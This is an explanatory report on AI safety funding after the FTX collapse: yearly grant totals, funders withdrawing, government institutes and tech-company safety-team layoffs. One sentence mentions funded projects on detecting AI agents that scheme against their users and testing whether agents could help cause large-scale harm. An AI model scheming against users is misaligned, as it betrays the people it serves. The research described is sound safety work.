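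Discussing the moral question openly also carried a legal risk. When Lightcone Infrastructure discussed its FTX money in an earlier fundraising appeal, a commenter warned that this openness might encourage people to sue.

On balance, an organisation with unspent money and other donors had a strong moral reason to return it, even if the estate was unlikely to sue. An individual who had already finished the work had a much weaker reason to return the money. The discussion of Aceso Under Glass's essay compares a cancer charity with a worker. A charity that has to repay a gift ends up roughly where it would have been without the gift, and the research the money funded still exists, but a worker who hands back a salary has worked for months without pay. A student who had spent a $5,000 FTX grant on rent during a summer of AI safety research was in much the same position as the worker.

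## Did total AI safety funding fall after 2022, and how fast did it recover?

Philanthropic funding for AI safety probably fell by about a fifth from 2022 to 2023 and returned to roughly its 2022 level in 2024. By 2025 it was far higher. These estimates depend heavily on which grants one counts. The FTX collapse coincided with a slump in technology shares and cryptocurrency, which made other donors poorer. People who needed small grants had a worse year than the totals suggest. The field kept growing, although the available headcounts are too crude to show a brief slowdown.

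### The yearly totals

The most useful series of funding totals is in Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which adds up the main funders' grants for work on risks from advanced AI. It leaves out work on fairness, privacy and disinformation, and its main chart also excludes academic grants and companies' own spending. In the table, the figures for 2022 come from the 2023 edition and those for 2023 from the 2025 edition. Most of the later figures come from Manifund.

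| Year | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund | FTX Future Fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No total | No total | No total | Not yet open | At least $31M |
| 2022 | $73M | $7M | $5M | $32M awarded | $117M |
| 2023 | $46M | $30M | $4M | Closed | $80M |
| 2024 | $64M (unconfirmed) | $41M, all causes | Over $5M planned | Closed | About $110M |
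| 2025 | $324M to $409M | $35M, all causes | $1M | Closed | $360M to $445M |
| 2026 (expected) | $1B, all catastrophic risks | $64M, all causes | $4M (successor fund) | Closed | About $1.07B |

The 2021 total is a minimum. It counts a five-year, $11 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and two gifts worth $19.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group. It excludes a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. McAleese also left this donation out of the chart. Including it would put 2021 above every other year before 2026, although researchers could not spend most of the money at the time.

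If one counts everything the Future Fund awarded, total funding fell by 31% in 2023. But grantees probably received only about half of the fund's $32 million, and counting only that half gives about $101 million for 2022 and a fall of a fifth. The other three funders' combined giving fell only from $85 million in 2022 to $80 million in 2023. Some of the 2022 money probably replaced FTX money. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million, exactly what the center had received from FTX and was setting aside for FTX's creditors.

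Flat funding was still a setback for a field that had been growing. McAleese found that funding had increased by an average of about $13 million a year. At that rate, the three surviving funders would have given about $98 million in 2023.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants fell by 37% in 2023, while those of Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund roughly quadrupled. The way the grants are counted exaggerates both changes. McAleese's later edition includes Lightspeed Grants, a new programme funded mainly by Tallinn, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total. Open Philanthropy often makes large grants that last several years, so its grantees could still have been spending a 2022 award in 2023.

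The figures for 2024 are the least reliable. Longterm Wiki cites McAleese's overview for Open Philanthropy's $63.6 million but labels it as money raised, which is odd for a funder that mostly gives money away. Coefficient Giving's estimates imply a much larger total for the field, between $450 million and $750 million. It put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times as much as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. It gave no breakdown, but the estimate may include smaller funders and policy and training grants that McAleese's method misses.

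Totals for Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding in 2025 differ. Its database lists $324.3 million from its main AI fund, and Manifund adds $85 million from a second fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving later said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up the field's institutions). Even $324.3 million is more than four times what McAleese counted for Open Philanthropy in 2022, but the real increase was probably smaller because the later figures cover more kinds of work.

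The $1 billion expected for 2026 includes biosecurity. The database is a poor check on that figure because it lists $240.6 million from the main AI fund so far in 2026 but omits three awards that total at least as much. Across the 13 funders that Manifund follows, giving would rise from about $566 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting.

Counting government and company money also makes the 2023 fall look smaller. The UK announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI and a group of AI companies each announced $10 million in grants late in 2023. McAleese also estimated that four companies were spending about $32 million a year on their own safety teams (range $19 million to $54 million). Total spending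 on AI safety may therefore have risen in 2023, but little of the new money was available to people who had lost personal grants in November 2022.

### The fall in donors' wealth

Meta's share price and the price of bitcoin both fell by almost two-thirds during 2022. The fall in Meta shares partly explains why Open Philanthropy's assets almost halved, though Open Philanthropy said the shares made up less of its portfolio than some people assumed. Press estimates of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune are a poor measure of the loss. He said in November 2022 that the Forbes estimate was about half of Bloomberg's, and that Bloomberg's was closer but left out about $3 billion held in foundations.

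Tallinn held cryptocurrency and presumably lost money too, but it is unclear how much. McAleese estimated Tallinn's net worth at about $900 million in both editions, so the estimates can't be used to measure his loss. Tallinn's fund still gave much more in 2023 than in 2022.

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for raising the standard that grants for long-term risks have to meet: FTX's former grantees would now be applying to it, its own assets had fallen, and the field was producing more proposals. It said in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* that it would judge FTX's grantees by the same standard as other applicants.

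To set the new bar, staff ranked nearly all the long-term grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose to keep it over the other. They then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, a fund lasts about 20 years if it spends 8% of its starting capital every year, and about 50 years if it spends 5.5%. On the 20-year plan, a donor with $10 billion could spend $800 million a year, or $400 million after losing half the fortune.

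Finally, they divided the ranked grants into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything above each one. Open Philanthropy decided to fund the top four tiers, and the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant was quick to assess. About 40% of the money it had granted in the previous 18 months would have met the stricter standard, and about 70% the looser one. Its best single estimate was that 55% would have qualified.

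By early 2023, Open Philanthropy had lifted its pause on new commitments, and it did not plan to cut its budget by nearly half. It expected spending on long-term risks to stay level or rise, and thought it could roughly double this spending before being on course to use up the capital within about 20 years. The fall in its assets alone therefore didn't force it to make fewer grants. Competition for its money, from new projects and from those FTX had left without funding, was probably the larger cause of its higher bar for grants.

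Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants fell in 2023 partly because of the timing of large grants, but its judgement may also have mattered more than its wealth. It later admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and in 2025 it was still catching up.

### The shortage of small grants in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for small projects and individual researchers, was less able to absorb the shock. Open Philanthropy provided 40% of its money in 2022, but in August 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with an offer to give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Both organisations wanted the fund to become more independent, partly because the FTX collapse had left small projects relying on so few donors. In the short term, however, the fund lost guaranteed income when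 other donations were low.

In *EA Funds organisational update*, calebp, the head of the fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, expected the public to give about $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000. The fund's managers believed they could make $1 million a month in worthwhile grants, so they would have to turn down about $640,000 worth of good projects each month. calebp blamed the fall in donations partly on technology shares and cryptocurrency. Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, thought in an appeal for money that FTX was the main cause, because other organisations that had lost FTX money were competing for the same donors.

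One manager, calebp, estimated that an extra $1.27 million in public donations over six months would close the gap, while the other, Linch, asked for $2 million. The limit on Open Philanthropy's match explains most of the difference. The extra $1.27 million would have brought public donations to about $2 million, which would have required a $4 million match, but Open Philanthropy had promised no more than $3.5 million. Linch also included $200,000 for running costs.

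The fund's acceptance rate was 19% in one round in 2021 and 54% in another, so even a reliable rate for 2023 would be hard to interpret. The managers' comments give a better idea of what it was turning down. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications, but the fund was on course to accept a much smaller share. Oliver Habryka, another manager, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen, but was less sure about anything beyond about $2 million. Many of the applicants had just finished MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and needed money to continue the research they had started there.

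The appeal worked quickly, raising about $1.1 million by 13 September, or $3.3 million with the match. By then, Linch no longer thought the fund would be very short of money over the next six months. The match was full by 21 December. The fund still granted only $6.67 million in 2023, compared with $10 million to $12 million in 2022. AI projects received a larger share of the total, so its AI safety grants fell much less, from $5 million to $4.3 million by McAleese's estimate.

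The shortage may also have discouraged people who never applied. One reader of calebp's announcement was inclined to spend only a few hours on safety work and look for a high-paying job so they could donate.

### Did the field stop growing?

The field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. Technical research staff doubled, while policy and other non-technical staff increased fivefold. The 2022 figure is uncertain. It comes from *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, whose readers thought it overstated the size of several groups, and its estimate for Epoch AI was revised from ten people to four.

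*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted 604 technical staff in 2025, more than the 484 predicted by the 2022 forecast, which used a model based on the earlier data. However, the later count included more organisations than the earlier one, so the higher figure is not good evidence that the shock did little damage.

Neither count can show what happened in 2023. The later one uses each organisation's 2025 size for every year since it started, so Google DeepMind appears to have had 30 safety researchers in 2010. A group that fell from 20 people to 10 in 2023 and was back to 20 by 2025 would appear to have had 20 throughout.

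Organisations' start dates are more informative. The technical list has 14 groups that began in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. A year in which new research groups had trouble raising money could explain the dip in 2023, but the numbers are small and the dip could easily be chance. On the policy list, the number of new groups rose each year, from four in 2022 to seven in 2023 and 11 in 2024, though some of them are government bodies.

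Both lists probably omit many of the people the shock hurt most. A researcher living on a personal grant would not usually be listed as an organisation, and a project that closed quickly could easily be left out. AI Safety Support, for example, is on neither list. Its leader decided to close it around this time and said that dealing with EA Funds was a significant reason, but did not say whether the problem was money.

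### Was money or people the limit?

If the field had more money than good people to spend it on, losing about $20 million would have done little harm. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argued that the field was shorter of people than of money, because a donor can provide money quickly but a researcher needs years of training. MATS had about 460 applicants for its summer 2023 programme and accepted about 60. McAleese estimated that the programme cost less than $1 million and concluded that neither applicants nor money had been the main problem. People who could mentor researchers, or set up another programme like it, were scarcer.

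Later evidence also suggests a shortage of experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026, but found too few senior researchers to supervise them. It also reported that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were making AI safety grants, so they sometimes missed good projects for lack of time. However, these findings describe a field with several times as much money as in 2023, so it would be surprising if money were still the main limit.

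The Long-Term Future Fund is better evidence for 2023, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Experienced grantmakers wanted to fund MATS graduates, whom the program had already selected and given mentors, but had too little money. The fund's managers were asking for donations, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but Habryka's judgement is more credible because he had doubts about anything beyond $2 million.

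McAleese suggests asking whether the field would gain more from another talented researcher or from that person's salary, perhaps $100,000. In the summer of 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund would have gained more from the salary, because it had good applicants waiting. An organisation looking for someone to lead a research team would have gained more from the researcher, since another $100,000 would not have produced one. New researchers lacked money while established groups lacked leaders, so both sides of the debate over whether money or talent was scarcer could be right about the part of the field they knew.

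The shortage of money in 2023 may have contributed to the later shortage of mentors, because someone who left the field that year for lack of a small grant might have been supervising others by 2026. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a MATS report that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, so most of them evidently found a way to continue. MATS graduates were among the strongest candidates, though, and people from less well-known programmes may have found it harder.

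The shock probably did lasting harm to some new researchers and small projects, but little to established groups. Its effect on the field's growth is much harder to determine, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The attention that followed brought in new researchers, and governments began to spend more. AI safety could have grown quickly after 2022 and still have been smaller than it would have been with FTX's money, but there is no way to observe how the field would have grown after ChatGPT if it had not lost a major funder.

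The Future Fund's payment records would allow a narrower comparison. Researchers whose money arrived just before 10 November 2022 were probably much like those due to be paid just after. If both groups were equally likely to be working in AI safety three years later, losing a grant probably did little permanent damage to people's careers. The comparison would still miss projects that nobody proposed in 2023 because no one seemed likely to fund them.

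## What happens when a funder withdraws without a market crash?

Funders sometimes leave while they still have plenty of money. Since 2023, several AI safety funders have stopped or reduced their grants because their leaders were overstretched, disliked being answerable for certain grantees, or wanted to work on something else. Their grantees usually had months to look for other money, while FTX's had almost no notice, but some of those with more time still found no replacement. Government funding depends less on markets and on one donor's preferences, but a new government can change it quickly.

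### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas and by default would not take on new ones in the near future. These areas accounted for less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme, and Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving elsewhere. Open Philanthropy granted roughly $650 million in 2022, and 5% of a budget that size would be about $33 million a year.

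Good Ventures said it had expanded into too many areas too quickly, and that each one took time and energy from its leaders. A limit on money may have played some part, since Berger later noted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted. But in the discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz wrote that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than capital. He felt responsible for what grantees did, and he couldn't know them all. He first tried to assess grants one by one, but his first impressions poorly predicted which ones would cause trouble later. He therefore stopped funding whole categories where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble, knowing that some of the work was valuable.

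Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas, but a commenter on Berger's post named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and digital minds. Research on digital minds concerns whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a possible new area, so in that field the decision mostly prevented future grants. Good Ventures also ruled out "rationality community building", meaning support for the network of people around LessWrong who try to reason more clearly. Many of them work on AI safety or worry about it.

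Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, argued that the policy was closer to a blacklist of associations and methods than to a shorter list of priorities. Moskovitz replied that only broad exclusions would reduce the problems enough. He also disliked what he saw as the rationality community's habit of welcoming people with fringe opinions, and no longer wanted to be responsible for it. They disagreed about whether the policy was wise, but gave fairly similar accounts of how it worked. A group could be ineligible because of the community it belonged to, however good its AI safety work was.

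Good Ventures reversed part of the decision in October 2025. It became willing to fund work on digital minds and a few smaller areas, and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects. Commenters had argued for months about whether Open Philanthropy avoided right-of-centre groups, and the change suggests there had been some restriction. People who needed this money to start a career in digital minds would have waited about sixteen months.

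### What the grantees lost

Lightcone Infrastructure lost its Open Philanthropy funding in stages. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes an earlier award of $4.5 million over two years. The next award, described in *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*, was $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects. Habryka recalled that, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him it would fund only LessWrong. Good Ventures' later decision made Lightcone ineligible for any further grants.

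Good Ventures was only partly responsible for the drop in Lightcone Infrastructure's budget from $8 million a year to $3 million. Much of the change came in 2023, before the announcement, and FTX's collapse had already removed another large funder. Lightcone roughly estimated that it had lost two-thirds of its 2022 funding base, and that another sixth would pay for work it had already done with FTX money.

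The remaining large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could not simply fill the gap, because about half of its recommenders usually had to stand aside from decisions about Lightcone due to friendships with its staff. In a small field, the people best placed to judge a group often have a conflict of interest. Lightcone raised $1 million each from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. It also earned about $1.8 million in 2024 by renting out its conference venue, although the venue cost more than that to run. Its later appeal, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, had raised about $1.46 million of a $2 million goal. Lightcone survived, but it had a smaller budget and had to secure its income again each year.

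Other grantees described their losses in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum discussion from later in 2024. Most worked on animal welfare, but they are useful for comparison because they lost the same funder for the same reasons. The Shrimp Welfare Project had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80% to 90% of its money. Its grant ran until the end of 2025, about eighteen months after the announcement, and McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to cover the gap for another year. The fund also agreed to cover insect welfare work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, until 2026. Rethink Priorities raised some money for its research on digital sentience but secured no long-term commitments. Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers, lost access to Open Philanthropy's community-building grants when these stopped covering work with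 minors, and its head knew of no funder that had stepped in.

These groups volunteered their stories, and a group that had closed would have been less likely to reply. Even the successful cases are only partly reassuring. The Shrimp Welfare Project had long notice and found a rich donor, but it went from depending on one foundation to depending on another, whose funding also has an end date.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

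The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026 with about $3.7 million still to spend. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's lead explained that he and his colleagues thought their other work was more valuable, and that other funders now made many of the small grants that had been rare when the fund began in 2017. He also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop the deep knowledge grantmakers need, because it leaves little time for research or building organisations.

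Another reason was legal and administrative. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants its lead most wanted to make were difficult for that kind of charity because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he chose projects partly to suit the charity. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

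The fund had been shrinking for some time. Manifund estimates that it gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but the fund's public database lists only $1.2 million for 2025. The number of grants fell from between 100 and 200 a year to 20. The database is probably incomplete, because its total for 2026 more than doubled in two weeks when the fund added seven older grants. But even if the true figure for 2025 were twice as high, the fund's giving would have fallen by more than half. The decline from its busiest years is steeper. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund made 327 grants worth $12.16 million in a single reporting period.

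The closure was orderly. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. Where applicants agreed, the managers passed almost all outstanding applications to Lightcone Commons, so people didn't have to start again. One reader pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. The managers had avoided one conflict of interest by getting Lightcone to waive its fees, but conflicts arising from these personal ties are much harder to remove.

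EA Funds gave the new fund a full-time head and much the same purpose as the old one, which is to make early grants, usually below $150,000, to people and projects that larger funders overlook. The old fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. At that average, the new fund's starting $0.9 million would pay for about 21 grants, so it needs other donors to come close to the old fund's pace. It gives a response time of six to eight weeks but has warned applicants that it is currently slower. None of its grants were public by 1 November 2026, although the database did not yet cover the months when it would have made the first ones.

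BlueDot Impact provided the main replacement. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, and it decided on its smallest grants in about five days. The average grant was only about $7,200, so many could not have replaced a researcher's salary, but BlueDot also offers up to $200,000 to people changing careers. Only 27 of the grants, worth $12,012 in total, were made before 2026. In 2025, small applicants could still turn to Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers or to Manifund, where donors gave about $6 million that year. Still, 2025 was probably harder for them than the months after the fund officially closed.

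Losing staff can also slow a funder that has no plans to withdraw. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not announced any recipients from two funding calls it had expected to decide in the summer. The delay may have had another cause, but any such delay can leave researchers waiting for their salaries.

### Two smaller disappointments

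The Navigation Fund rescued several animal welfare groups, but AI safety researchers seem to have received much less from it than they expected. According to a 2023 forum post, the fund was hiring someone to distribute $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that this money does not seem to have materialised and that the plan is no longer on the fund's website. The promise may have been less definite than it sounded, because EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* also gives $20 million as the yearly target for all the fund's causes combined.

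Lack of money is unlikely to explain the Navigation Fund's withdrawal. Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, which is based on tax filings, lists assets of about $1.3 billion in 2024 and nine grants worth $35.1 million. A $20 million AI programme would have used less than 2% of those assets each year. The harm from the withdrawal is hard to see because nobody is known to have lost a promised grant. It would have fallen on people who delayed projects until the programme opened, or on other donors who expected the fund to cover the area.

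The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from these companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, which had administered the fund, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the work. The fund later awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects included tools for detecting AI agents that scheme against their users and tests of whether AI agents could help cause large-scale harm.

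The Forum has said it will use the remaining money for narrow research projects on urgent problems. It has not announced that the fund will close, but Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The companies made a one-off contribution and apparently have not topped it up, so the fund could wind down without their withdrawing any money. Applicants could have seen from the start that $10 million would not last long. The companies were already putting money into other programmes, so the end of this fund would not show that they were giving less overall.

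### The change of government in the United States

The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and within months NIST had dismissed some of its probationary staff, who had fewer job protections. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tested advanced models, but the department put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

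The count of 10 people at the new centre in September 2025 does not measure how many the institute had lost, because many NIST staff did not work on AI safety and some people left by choice.

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, also began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants for projects on diversity and misinformation. Misinformation research is closer to the work of trust-and-safety teams than to alignment, so the number of cancelled grants is a poor measure of the damage to AI safety research. But the cancellations showed academics that a government grant might end early.

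Federal support for AI safety did not end, however. The renamed centre is a partner in AI Forge, whose second round of university grants had a deadline of 6 November 2026. An alignment researcher at an American university could therefore have a better chance of a federal grant than the removal of "safety" from the institute's name suggests. But the awards last only one year, and each round depends on the government's priorities at the time.

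### The British institute and its partners

The UK also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but gave it a stable budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology allocated it £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30, a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £57 million would have bought three years earlier. The freeze would strain the institute if salaries for AI researchers kept rising much faster than other prices.

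The institute has still grown. According to DSIT's accounts for 2025–26, it had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 advanced models and had agreements with the major developers that gave it access to their systems. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* says the institute's £240 million comes from a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also pays for more public computing power and a unit to work with British AI companies. The institute is therefore part of a plan for economic growth. This may protect it while ministers believe that safety helps the industry, but it may also have to compete with the plan's other projects.

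The institute's Alignment Project brings in money from outside the department. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million when more partners joined. Its first round drew over 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its partners include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, two British public research funders, AI companies and several philanthropic organisations.

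OpenAI's contribution, unlike most of the others, is public. The company gave £5.6 million, which is 21% of the total and almost half of the £12 million the project announced when OpenAI joined. If the money were spread evenly, OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. Technology companies' combined share is larger because others contribute too. If OpenAI withdrew, projects that already have grants could continue, but the next round could be noticeably smaller.

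In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia also committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued it at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. Researchers can use it to run larger experiments but not to pay salaries, so it would be a poor substitute for grants if a company or a minister withdrew funding.

AI companies' contributions to the Alignment Project don't make the AI Security Institute financially dependent on them. The project's entire £27 million is less than half of the institute's government budget for one year. The academics who receive the project's grants are more exposed than the institute's staff. A conflict of interest would also matter most in their research, because some of them study weaknesses in methods that the contributing companies use.

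### Does public money steady the field?

Public money helps protect the field against a market shock. The British allocation does not depend on the price of Meta shares or on one donor's interest in AI, and it extends to 2030, while few private grants in the field last more than three years. In 2024 Berger, speaking for the largest private funder, called heavy reliance on Good Ventures a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

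But the British figures are planned budgets, which a government can revise. The UK must hold a general election by August 2029, a few months into the last year of the settlement. A new government might keep the institute but change its purpose, as the Trump administration did in the United States. This change would be hard to see in a budget table, because the money and most of the staff could remain while researchers moved from alignment to cybersecurity or industrial standards.

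Political change can also affect many recipients at once. Good Ventures excluded certain areas but continued to fund others, and the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants could try BlueDot. But a new administration can change the direction of a testing institute and cancel university grants in the same spring. Other funders may replace a $40,000 grant within weeks, but a government body's agreements with AI developers would be much harder for them to replace.

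The amount of warning varies within both groups. An election date is public years ahead, although its result and the policies that follow are not. Among private funders, Good Ventures' grant to the Shrimp Welfare Project had eighteen months left, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant in October 2026, three days after announcing its results, because it objected to the researcher's public statements. He had already received an earlier, faster grant from the fund, but the donors would not pay the rest. Even a patient donor may therefore withdraw quickly when the reason is reputation.

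Private donors are not fully insulated from politics either. Moskovitz mentioned anxiety about possible retaliation for his political work as one of the burdens that money could not offset. Fear of an administration might lead a donor to reduce controversial grants just as that administration cuts public ones. But private money can sometimes move in the opposite direction to government policy, and ProPublica or an independent policy group could hardly rely on the government it criticises for most of its income.

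Public funding gives the most stability to people who already work at an institution. A professor at an American university can apply to AI Forge, and a British civil servant at the AI Security Institute has a budget planned for several years. An independent researcher in Berkeley who loses a private grant is not eligible for AI Forge and would probably turn to BlueDot, Manifund or the Transformative AI Fund. A second private funder willing to decide within a month would help that researcher more than a large government programme.

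## What did the technology layoffs of 2022–23 remove from safety teams?

The technology layoffs of 2022–23 cut hundreds of jobs from platforms' trust-and-safety teams. The responsible-AI teams that review products for bias and misuse lost only dozens, but they were so small that several disappeared. Some companies that closed a team moved most of its members to other work instead of dismissing them. Few of these companies had alignment researchers at the time, so the layoffs are only indirect evidence of how a slump would affect alignment research.

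### The scale of the layoffs

The tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted nearly 160,000 technology job cuts in 2022 and another 101,000 in the first six weeks of 2023, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink ‘trust and safety’ teams* (2023). The weekly pace in early 2023 was therefore about five times the 2022 average. By late March, the total since the start of 2022 had passed 300,000, according to Bove's *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023).

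Most of the large companies were still profitable. They had hired heavily during the pandemic, when people working from home used their products more, and in early 2023 most technology companies were still much larger than three years before (Associated Press, *Tech layoffs are piling up*, 2023). Investors also wanted lower costs, and *Google parent Alphabet is slashing 12,000 jobs* (Love, Alba and Bergen, 2023) linked Google's cuts to this pressure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that he took full responsibility for the decisions that led to the cuts.

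Twitter's financial problem was more urgent. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 for $44 billion, partly with almost $13 billion of debt that cost about $1.5 billion a year in interest. He said that Twitter was losing $4 million a day and that he had no choice but to cut jobs (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022). That is $1.46 billion a year, about the same as the interest. Much of the pressure on Twitter's budget may therefore have come from how Musk financed the purchase, and only some of it from the wider slump.

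### Twitter

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team studied whether the company's algorithms treated people fairly. It had earlier fixed an image-cropping tool that seemed to favour white faces, according to a Financial Times article on the site Creatori di Futuro. Under Musk, Twitter dismissed all but one member of the team, according to a CNBC report quoted in AlterNet's *Fact-checking on social media becoming a thing of the past*.

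The team knew that Musk planned to close it, so its members hurried to publish months of research in the weeks before he took over Twitter. They were also studying political bias, and former employees thought this research could have helped platforms avoid penalising particular viewpoints. Outside researchers could still read the published papers, but they could not easily continue the work without access to Twitter's internal data and systems.

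Twitter at first cut its trust-and-safety staff less than the company as a whole. *Twitter exec says 50% employees lost jobs following acquisition* (Dang, 2022) reported layoffs of 15% in trust and safety and 50% across the company. Both figures came from Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of safety, who also said that front-line moderators had been affected least (Engadget, *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’*). Roth was trying to reassure users and advertisers just before the US midterm elections, so he had a reason to choose favourable figures.

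In January 2023 Twitter dismissed at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, according to *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023). They included the head of site integrity for Asia-Pacific and staff who had worked on misinformation policy, appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, who had replaced Roth, confirmed that several people had gone but disputed part of this account. She said Twitter had combined some teams under one leader, cut roles in areas without enough work to justify them, and hired more people for appeals.

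X, formerly Twitter, told Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that its trust-and-safety staff had shrunk by a third since Musk's takeover, according to the regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. The number of safety engineers had fallen by 80%, public policy staff by almost 80%, and directly employed moderators by more than half.

If engineers and employed moderators each lost more than half their number while the total fell by only a third, some larger group lost far fewer people, probably contract moderators. Contractors mostly apply existing rules to one post at a time, while engineers build the tools that find abusive posts and send them to moderators. A company that keeps its contractors and loses four-fifths of its safety engineers can handle a similar number of complaints for a while, but it will struggle to respond when abusers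 change their methods.

### Microsoft

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team on 6 March 2023, as part of a round of 10,000 layoffs. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They helped product teams apply the company's general AI principles and designed a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that a reorganisation in October 2022 had already reduced the team to about seven.

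The layoffs therefore account for only a small part of the team's decline. In October, Microsoft moved most of the other members elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that its work was "evolving" and would not go away, and that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because the pressure had not changed. Montgomery did not present the reorganisation as a way to save money, so the financial slump is a poor explanation for the larger of the two cuts.

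Microsoft replied that it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI, including new teams that had grown, and an Office of Responsible AI that sets company-wide rules. A spokesman quoted by Prasashan said fewer than ten people had lost their jobs. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the seven or so people in the closed team were at most about 3.5% of Microsoft's responsible-AI staff, a smaller share than the almost 5% of jobs it cut overall. But Microsoft didn't say how many of these people worked on responsible AI full time.

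Former members mainly complained that nobody else did the same job. Product teams read the Office of Responsible AI's principles but didn't know how to apply them, and Ethics and Society had shown them how. Moving its members into product teams could have worked well if they had kept enough time and authority to continue this work. The seven who stayed on the team found they were too few to carry out its plans.

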